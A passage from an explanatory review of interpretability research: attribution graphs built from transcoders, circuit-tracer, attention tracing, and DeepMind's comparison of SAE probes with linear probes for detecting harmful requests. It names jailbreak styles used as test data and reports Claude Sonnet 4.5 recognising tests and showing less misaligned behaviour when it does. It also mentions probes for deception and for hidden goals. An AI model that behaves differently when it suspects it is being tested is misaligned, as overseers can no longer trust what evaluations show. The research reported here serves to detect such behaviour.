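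A model that disagrees with the original half the time can't reliably explain any particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the CLT's error in reconstructing each MLP output, and add these errors back as constants. They also freeze the normalization denominators and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones. The connections between features are then linear, and the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds.

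The local model is constructed to give exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere.

### From features to a graph

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: active features, the tokens of the prompt, reconstruction errors and the likely output tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

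$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^\top J_\ell\; e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ its decoder for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ the encoder of $t$. The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up every route from one to the other through the frozen attention layers and the residual stream. This extends the product that Dunefsky and colleagues used for single-layer transcoders. The total input to a feature, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges.

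Suppose a "Digital" feature has strength 2 and two decoders that write before the target layer. Their dot products with the target's encoder are 0.6 and 0.2, and attention passes on half of each, so the edge weight is 2 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8. If an error node, which nobody can interpret, adds 0.3, the target receives 1.1. With a threshold of 1, the target is active but would be inactive without the error node.

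Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a made-up acronym. They gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". About a hundred features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

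$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

For example, if an output gets 75% of its input from a feature and 25% directly from a token, and the feature gets all of its input from the same token, the token's influence on the output is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 1. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. On a similar prompt, with the acronym IASG, the default settings left 55 nodes, a looser setting left 236, and a stricter one left 27.

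The researcher then groups similar features by hand. Three features in the DAG graph respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, so the researcher merges them into one "supernode". The grouped graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features activate features for producing its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG", and then to the output. Other features respond to text inside an acronym. Direct edges also run from each word to the output.

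### Checking a graph by intervention

The graph describes the local replacement model, so its paths are hypotheses about the original model. To test them, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's strength in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Because a CLT feature writes to many layers, they alter its contributions over a chosen range of layers, otherwise hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, and recompute the later layers. They also keep the attention patterns frozen during these tests.

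In the DAG case, they reversed the sign of every feature in a group. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Both results fit the graph. But reversing "say _A", a group with only one feature, hardly affected the output until they multiplied its strength by −5.

These intervention tests are more lenient than they look. With attention frozen, an edge between two features is linear, so an intervention is almost certain to confirm it. Only the effects further downstream are a real test. The team also usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect.

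In a broader check, the researchers removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The local replacement model as a whole did less well. One layer after a disturbance, its response had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original model's, but the two diverged quickly over later layers. The graphs therefore seem fairly reliable for short chains of features and much less reliable for long ones.

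### What the graph leaves out

"National" has almost no influence in the DAG graph, although the model had to account for the N already being there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where attention goes, which the method takes as given. In other cases, taking attention as given makes the graph useless. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word.

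Error nodes can hide just as much. The team asked Haiku to write malware in a request with scrambled capital letters, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team could not trace the refusal to its source. Attribution graphs also show only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off, so a graph of a confident wrong answer will not include them unless the researcher adds them.

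A graph also covers only one prompt. In their introduction to a joint post by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath say they think the method has nonetheless helped researchers form hypotheses. The contributors call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Combining graphs is difficult because features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

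### How much depends on the CLT

Ameisen and colleagues note that PLTs or plain neurons can replace the CLT in this procedure, and that better methods than CLTs will probably come along. They compared CLTs with PLTs on the 18-layer model, using 10 million features for each. The path lengths below come from a prompt about capital cities, and the two scores come from the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone".

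| Measure | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output without starting at an error node. The two dictionaries are nearly equal on each step, but errors have more chances to enter a longer path. If 80% of the input to each step is free of error, 60% remains after 2.3 steps, while at 78% per step, 40% remains after 3.7 steps. These figures are close to the measured scores, so shorter paths may account for most of the CLT's lead. The shorter paths are also where CLTs are most likely to misrepresent the original model. Thresholded neurons scored well below both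 dictionaries.

Comparing cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) at equal numbers of features favors CLTs, because they have many more weights. In a 26-layer model with the same number of features in each layer, a CLT feature has one encoder and an average of 13.5 decoders, so the CLT is about seven times as large as a set of PLTs. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some measures and about equal on others. In the joint post, Lindsey and colleagues report that CLTs outperformed PLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B even with the same number of weights, but that PLTs were "not dramatically worse".

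They also found that better reconstruction does not ensure a better graph. Skip transcoders, which had clearly beaten SAEs on prediction loss, reconstructed GPT-2's MLP outputs better than plain PLTs but did not get higher replacement scores. One possible reason is that the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers. When they trained skip transcoders further to match GPT-2's predictions, the mismatch fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Someone choosing a dictionary for circuit tracing therefore can't rely on the measures in a suite's technical report.

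Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of CLTs for the open Gemma 2 models.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | Time on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2M | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5M | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 hours |

Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, and Gemma Scope used more than a fifth of that. Training both CLTs would therefore take about an eighth as much computation as Gemma Scope, though they would have far fewer features and cover only the MLP layers. Many university groups could afford to train the first CLT. Memory and storage may be harder to obtain than computing time. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a billion tokens of activations from every layer of Llama 3.2 1B take up more than 130 terabytes, although training without stored activations is possible.

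A group that replaces its dictionaries keeps some parts of the procedure and has to redo others.

| Step | What a new dictionary changes |
|---|---|
| Training | Everything, for every layer |
| Feature labels and example passages | The group has to make them again |
| Error correction | Same calculation, new errors |
| Freezing attention and normalization | Nothing |
| Edge weights | Same formula, with one decoder per feature for PLTs |
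| Pruning and display | Nothing |
| Grouping into supernodes | The researcher has to redo it by hand |
| Interventions | Same idea, though PLTs do not need a range of layers |

The mathematics and the code carry over to a new dictionary, but the labels, the groups and every finished graph are specific to the old one. Manual labeling matters a good deal because Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

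### The circuit-tracer library

Two members of Anthropic's fellowship program wrote open-source code for the procedure, and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built it into that site. Anthropic announced the release in *Open source circuit tracing*. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that the library finds, displays and tests circuits but relies on dictionaries trained elsewhere. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint post.

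The library accepts PLTs and CLTs from any source. Whoever adds a set must supply the weights, a file that specifies where the transcoder reads and writes, and example passages in Neuronpedia's format for every feature. Some sets also need a new loading function. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists PLTs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, five Qwen 3 models and the Gemma 3 family, and CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B.

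The change of method made one part of Gemma Scope, its PLTs for Gemma 2, more useful. In the 2024 suite they were a small addition to more than 2,000 SAEs, but circuit-tracer loads them when a user enters "gemma". Hanna and colleagues used them to trace how Gemma 2 2B completes the Spanish sentence "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" and found separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they reversed and doubled the Spanish features, the model continued in English.

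Hanna and colleagues also trained a CLT with 2.5 million features for the same model and prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph contained features for Texas. They multiplied these by −4 and set the features for California, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This supports the idea that the model identifies the state first, although the changes were far outside the normal range of these features.

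The library has changed along with the dictionaries. According to Decode Research's *Releases* page, it added support for CLTs in version 0.2.0, for the transcoders of Gemma Scope 2 in version 0.3.0, and for TopK transcoders in version 0.5.0. Version 0.3.1 fixed a mistake in how the library handled skip transcoders, which had made the error nodes in some Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 graphs too large. Anyone who had drawn conclusions from those graphs needed to regenerate the graphs, even though the model and the dictionary were the same.

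### Circuits from SAEs

The SAEs that make up most of Gemma Scope do not fit this procedure because they leave the MLP layers in place. The paths between their features therefore stay nonlinear even when attention and normalization are frozen.

Researchers built circuits from SAE features anyway, by estimating each feature's effect. The most direct way to measure an effect is to set the feature to zero and run the model again, which takes one run per active feature. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used gradients instead, which are much faster but, according to Hanna and colleagues, give lower-quality estimates.

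The earlier Austin example shows how a gradient can overstate an input's effect. Its MLP unit computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(t + c - 1)$, where $t$ stood for "Texas" and $c$ for "capital". With $t = 2$ and $c = 0$, the output is 1. Setting $t$ to zero reduces the output to 0, so the actual effect of "Texas" is 1. The gradient with respect to $t$ is also 1, but multiplying it by $t$ gives an estimated effect of 2, because the calculation ignores that the unit switches off once $t$ falls to 1.

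Approximate circuits can still be useful. Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a way to stop a classifier from relying on irrelevant information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells doctors from nurses but partly uses the person's gender. A researcher looks through the circuit, finds features such as one for feminine pronouns, and removes them. The researcher needs to know which features matter, but doesn't need exact edge weights. Marks and colleagues also automatically generated thousands of circuits for behaviors that nobody had chosen in advance.

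Two months later, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) inserted modules that made paths through the nonlinear MLP layers strictly linear. It examined three known circuits in GPT-2 small. Ameisen and colleagues name this paper and the work of Dunefsky and colleagues as the closest to their own, to which they added cross-layer features, error nodes and a better pruning method.

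### Explaining attention

Only four months after the first CLT graphs, Anthropic turned back to SAEs to deal with attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, started from the score that an attention head computes for a pair of tokens. The head is one of several units in an attention layer, and the score determines how much one token, the query, takes from another, the key. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the stream at the two tokens, the score is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$. Writing each vector as a sum of SAE features, with strengths $a$ and directions $v$, gives

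$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\, \big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big)$$

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term in the sum shows how much a pair of features attracts or repels attention.

A researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given edge, and transcoders make this hard because information can pass between features in distant layers through any combination of heads. With eight heads per layer, each layer offers nine routes, counting the one that skips attention. Five layers offer 9⁵, or 59,049, without counting routes that pass through other tokens. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighboring layers. They had tried two other solutions, including SAEs on attention outputs alongside transcoders, but these accumulated larger errors. The SAEs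 they chose don't provide linear paths through the MLP layers, so the new edges may hold only for the prompt being studied.

The new graphs did explain the "Aunt Sally" prompt. At the first "Sally", some attention heads attend to a title before a name and copy over the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", later heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku predicted common aunt names instead.

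They also found that when Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads respond if the stated color fits the banana and others respond if it does not. Unexpectedly, Haiku did not seem to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the stated one. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the input to these heads was enough to turn the answer from yes to no.

The revised method uses residual-stream SAEs at every layer, which Gemma Scope provides for its two smaller models, so in this respect it suits the 2024 suite better than the original method did. However, the SAEs cannot simply be loaded into the circuit-tracer library, because it was built around transcoders. In 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs that include attention, using tools from the research group OpenMOSS.

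### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

In the other revision, *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, also from July 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues questioned transcoders themselves. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the CLT describes part of the work with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and a complete account of addition would need a separate feature for each such combination. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers in a geometric pattern and add by simple operations on it. Lindsey and colleagues argue that transcoders "shatter" such computations into many features, and that capturing everything in a large model this way would take an astronomical number of them.

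Their alternative, which they call a MOLT, predicts the MLP output as

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The first factor works like a transcoder's encoder and decides whether unit $t$ is active. An active transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, but an active MOLT unit applies a matrix, $U_t V_t$, to the input, so the direction it writes in depends on the input. One active unit could therefore handle many related cases.

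Lindsey, Chen and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the same sparsity, the smallest MOLTs had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On the 18-layer model, MOLTs also matched the real layer's response to small input changes more closely than transcoders did, and transcoders matched it less closely as they grew. The team warns that poor tuning may have held back the largest transcoders, and describes the study as preliminary.

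Researchers could not add MOLTs to the existing graphs without changing the method. A MOLT unit has no fixed decoder direction, so the usual edge formula does not apply, and the units only make sense alongside a method, such as SAEs, that describes the activations they transform. The researchers drew graphs between SAE features and marked each edge with the units that carried it. Some edges were easy to interpret, but many went through units that respond to common words such as "is", and a "France" unit that connects "France" to "Paris" adds little to what the features already show. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) had independently proposed a very similar design, in which the matrices share weights so that each can be larger. It is still unclear which version is better.

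## Google DeepMind's probing results and its 2025 decision

In March 2025, as Anthropic was publishing its first attribution graphs, the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope announced that it would do less research on SAEs. Linear probes had outperformed SAEs on a practical task, but the team had not found a better way to decompose a model.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the comparison in an online post. They had no list of a model's true features to check SAEs against, so they could not tell how well SAEs worked. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something possible that other methods do not. They looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about and on which SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage. Even a close second would have encouraged them, as long as the SAE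 worked differently from the baseline.

### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to use activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to tell whether a user was asking for something harmful. The label depends on the request, not on the model's answer, so a harmful prompt still counts as harmful if it includes a successful jailbreak, which is text that gets around the model's safety training.

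Smith and colleagues tested the probes on other datasets, with jailbreaks and rewrites that had not appeared in training, because a detector is only useful if it also works on new kinds of prompts.

| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a set of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
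| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role-play in a coming-of-age show, a "cocky genius" persona, and a computer-generated suffix | "Evil confidant" and a prompt from the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Rewrites that make a prompt harmless | Count the words in it, or ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals, or list synonyms for its key words |
| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

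The rewrites keep the alarming words but change the request. A request to count the words in instructions for making a weapon, for example, should be labelled "harmless", but a detector that looks for dangerous vocabulary will flag it as harmful.

A linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation $x$. A $k$-sparse SAE probe gives weights to only $k$ features of the dictionary, with strengths $f_i(x)$:

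$$p_{\text{linear}}(x) = \mathrm{logistic}(w \cdot x + b)$$

$$p_{k}(x) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} w_i\, f_i(x) + b\Big), \qquad |S| = k$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The team chose the set $S$ of features in two ways, which gave similar results. They either took the features whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, or ran a regression with a penalty that removes most features and then refitted the weights of the rest. The probes read the residual stream at layer 20, where they were most reliable.

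The team scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Five or more features closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data and do almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. But these sparse probes did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution prompts.

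Smith and colleagues worried that their comparison had been unfair to the SAEs, because Gemma Scope's chat SAEs had been trained on the chat model's activations on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations. They trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the published ones. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Restarting some of the features before fine-tuning made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probe's prompts to the data. An owner of an older suite can therefore adapt it to chat with fairly little compute, but the adapted SAEs were still not competitive with the linear probe here.

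### What the usual measures miss

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of on the activation itself. The table shows how much the probes' performance fell.

| SAE | Training | Test, same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones Gemma Scope's reconstructions lower the AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.95, so the probe misranks roughly one pair in 20 instead of one in 1,000. These probes could use the whole reconstruction, so a limit on the number of features can't explain the drop. Smith and colleagues concluded that the SAEs discard relevant information. However, some of the drop might come from the new probe learning a different direction that fits the training data equally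 well.

Smith and colleagues also questioned the scores used to compare how well dictionaries can be labeled. These scores are usually simple averages over features, so a feature that is almost never active counts as much as one that is active all the time. Suppose a dictionary has 9,900 features that are each active on one token in 100,000 and have a label score of 0.9, and 100 features that are each active on one token in five and score 0.2. The simple average is 0.89. However, a typical token activates about 20 features, nearly all of them badly labeled, so an average weighted by frequency is only 0.20. They recommend reporting both averages.

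### Why sparse probes generalized worse

The team had expected the linear probe to do better than the SAE on familiar data, because only the probe learns from labels. They had expected the SAE to do better on unfamiliar data.

Smith and colleagues divide what a probe can learn into noise, which is specific to the training examples; spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original data but not elsewhere; and the true signal. Both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new examples from the same sources, so they had enough data to avoid fitting the noise. The difference must therefore lie in how well they separated the signal from spurious correlations. A linear probe can combine many weak cues, so it seemed more likely to pick up spurious ones. The team had assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and that a good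 dictionary would have a few features for each. A probe limited to a few features would then have to use the important ones.

Several things could explain this failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. It may depend on the judgment of whoever labeled the data, although it would then be surprising that the linear probe generalized so well. The concepts might be simple, but the SAE might have learned distorted versions of them, or missed some, so the probe had to approximate them with other features. Or the dictionary might represent spurious patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case limiting the number of features would not favor the real ones.

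Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Better training could fix distorted or missing features, but it wouldn't help if the concept was too complicated for any sparse probe. By the end, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have beaten the linear probe.

### The same comparison on 113 datasets

One task could have been unusually bad for SAEs, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 tasks, from recognizing basketball players to telling whether a headline had run on the front page. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote the paper, so the check wasn't entirely independent.

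Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that does best on the test data by luck. To avoid this, the group simulated a practitioner who chooses among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, by validation score. They then added SAE probes with 16 and 128 features to the options and measured how much the chosen method's test score changed. For example, if the best ordinary method scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the practitioner switches to the SAE probe and the test score falls by 0.02.

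With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit in this setting. They hoped SAEs would help when good data was scarce, and tested four such conditions.

| Condition | Range tested | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
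| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | 8 tasks, with translated or altered text | SAE probe worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, validation results don't reliably predict test results, so the group compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

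One of the translated tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A Gemma Scope feature labeled as mentions of living rooms or parlors had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text, because it did not activate on the French phrase. The label was accurate for English but did not mention the language, and a probe that relies on one or two such features has few other signals to use when they fail to activate.

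The group also asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank the top eight features by their labels, then removed those that looked irrelevant. This raised out-of-distribution scores on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the original drop, so spurious features were not the main reason these probes failed.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. That study used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had mostly used the last token. When they tried the same approach on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes used only the last token. When those probes could learn which tokens to use, the share fell to 8.7%, so well over half of the improvement had come from limiting them to the last token.

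They also tested whether SAEs had improved as probes by comparing eight designs, from the original ReLU version of October 2023 to the Matryoshka version of December 2024, on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that better reconstruction does not seem to have made SAEs better at probing. Someone who probed with an older SAE therefore had little reason to switch to a newer design.

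A reader of that post objected that the study used the same layer for every task. If the model does not clearly represent a concept at that layer, even a perfect SAE has no feature for it, while an ordinary probe can combine many weak clues. Someone replied that this could favor ordinary probes but doubted that it made a big difference. When Kantamneni and colleagues published the paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, they wrote that they could not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

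### Finding faults in the data

SAEs did help both groups find mistakes in their datasets. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, one of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues found in the data that only the harmless set contained questions, while all the harmful prompts were instructions. They also found other formatting differences, such as brackets at the end of a prompt, and removed them before the main comparison. This probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same patterns and generalized less well.

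Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that often conflicted with the labels of CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. CoLA labels "He will can go" as grammatical, for example. The group asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the official label for 25%. On the mislabeled sentences, the feature did considerably better than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. In another dataset, a punctuation feature showed that AI-written texts usually ended in a period and human-written texts in a space.

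However, simpler methods could find the same faults. Logistic regression also picked out mislabeled CoLA sentences, and when the group ran its AI-text classifier over millions of tokens of other text, the classifier was most active on punctuation. But Kantamneni and Engels found SAEs much more convenient because Neuronpedia already had labels and examples for the features. They also suspect that an ordinary probe, which combines everything into one direction, would hide a spurious pattern that was only the second or third most important.

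This use of a suite does not depend much on how current its model is. As Smith and colleagues point out, the faults are in the data, so a researcher can use Gemma 2 and its SAEs to check a dataset meant for a larger model that has no SAEs. Gemma Scope could remain useful for checking datasets long after people stop studying Gemma 2.

### The decision

Smith and colleagues wrote that their probing results were disappointing but would not have been enough on their own to change course. They also cited parallel work on other tasks. Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget knowledge about bioweapons by fixing the strength of related SAE features, and found this less effective than the baselines. Wu and colleagues found that simple methods beat SAEs at steering, which means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that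 linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. The clearest successes for SAEs involved simple concepts, such as keeping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods.

The team said it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. It would keep SAEs as one of its tools and might return to the research if someone made progress on their main problems. The team wrote that SAEs are not useless and that not everyone else should stop working on them, though it speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and what changes when a model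 is trained further.

The team also advised researchers who continued working on SAEs to spend less effort on the balance between sparsity and reconstruction and more on finding out what limits SAEs in practice. It named Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example because they address a known defect, feature absorption. It also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with less compute, even if quality drops somewhat, because an SAE can be useful without finding the model's true concepts.

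Smith and colleagues wrote that transcoders, another kind of dictionary, were also unlikely to be a "gamechanger any time soon", as were crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers or models together. They based this judgment on the methods' similarity to SAEs, since they had tested neither in the experiment. A linear probe uses labeled examples to find one direction for one concept rather than decomposing the model's activations, so it can replace an SAE only when the researcher already knows what to look for. The decision therefore came mainly from reassessing SAEs against simple baselines, not from finding a better decomposition method, and the team did not cite the age of Gemma 2 as a reason.

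### Samuel Marks's objection

Samuel Marks, who led the work on circuits from SAE features, argued that sparse probing does not test whether a dictionary is good. Even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into understandable features, Marks wrote, a probe that uses a few of them might generalize no better than an ordinary one. Marks thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they do not, in this view, interpretability in general is less useful for classification, and the problem is not specific to SAEs.

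Nanda replied that the probing result was one of several reasons for the decision. Other practical tests had failed too, SAEs had known defects such as absorption and missing features, and their few successes seemed narrow or were about discovery. Members of the team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. But Nanda thought that a tool justified on practical grounds should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. If probes can do this and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs, whether the SAE failed to learn the concept or the model has no such concept.

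Marks seems right about what sparse probing can show, and Smith and colleagues had conceded much of the point in their post. But the objection does not apply to the probes trained on whole reconstructions, which lost accuracy even with no limit on the number of features. The small language model with known units, in which an SAE recovered rather little of the true structure, is more direct evidence of the same problem. Nanda's answer is also enough for someone who just needs a detector, since they can choose the probe without knowing why it performed better.

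Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. SHIFT, the method from Marks's earlier paper, did this to stop a classifier of people's occupations from using gender. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well on that task. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive, but still valued SHIFT because it needs no labeled examples of the unwanted concept. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small version of the test Marks wanted, in which o1 selected features based on their labels, and the gains were modest.

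Rajamanoharan took a position between the two and compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. Such methods are good for a first look at a model or dataset, but often leave things out or draw boundaries in odd places. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method trained on labeled examples will probably work better. Rajamanoharan liked the CLT papers for accepting that people may need to correct a dictionary's output by hand, but was unsure whether SAEs lead to better hypotheses than methods that don't require much upfront work. A published suite removes most of that work for people who study its model, but someone has to repeat it for the next model.

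Marks agreed with most of this and had never expected more than approximate explanations from SAEs. Many others had hoped for a complete and accurate account of what a model computes, and Marks thought they had good reason to be disappointed.

### The pragmatic program

In December 2025 the team applied this reasoning to all its work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it dropped the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. The team now recommends that each project have a "North Star" (a goal that matters for the safety of future AI) and a "proxy task" (an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal). It also recommends that researchers try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and use complicated ones only if those fail.

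The team presented its own SAE research as a cautionary example. It had spent much of 2024 trying to lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, without knowing how low the error had to be or what a small improvement would make possible. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he learned little in the first half of 2024. The team then learned more from practical tasks, where SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of but did worse than simple methods when the researcher already knew which concept to detect or change.

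Both sources describe Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between its activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that SAEs did not beat this method, although a year earlier the DeepMind team would have predicted that SAEs would make such steering easier. It considers it possible but unlikely that the subtracted vector contained something that caused the bad behavior.

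The team says it is still excited about using SAEs for discovery, for example to find evidence that a model is scheming. Researchers have used SAEs to find that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or thing, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. The team does not consider lower reconstruction error a good goal in itself. It also reports an exception to the pattern in its results, in that SAEs seemed better for building classifiers that detect personal information, although they did worse when all the data was in English.

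By then the team doubted other dictionaries because it had found that transcoders and crosscoders had strengths and weaknesses similar to those of SAEs, and it thought the same lessons probably applied. But what counts as a simple method depends on what is already available. According to the post, anyone who has trained cross-layer transcoders and can easily make attribution graphs should treat them as a standard tool. Using an existing suite is therefore easier to justify than training a new one, though Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that month.

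## Interpreting models without a sparse dictionary

The Google DeepMind team had mostly compared SAEs with methods that work when a researcher already knows what to look for. In 2026 other groups asked whether researchers could also explore models open-endedly without a trained dictionary. Most went back to MLP neurons, which are part of the model and need no extra training. A team at Anthropic instead trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Both approaches are alternatives to SAEs and transcoders, so even a suite that stayed in use when researchers switched from one to the other could still lose its users.

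### Circuits built from neurons

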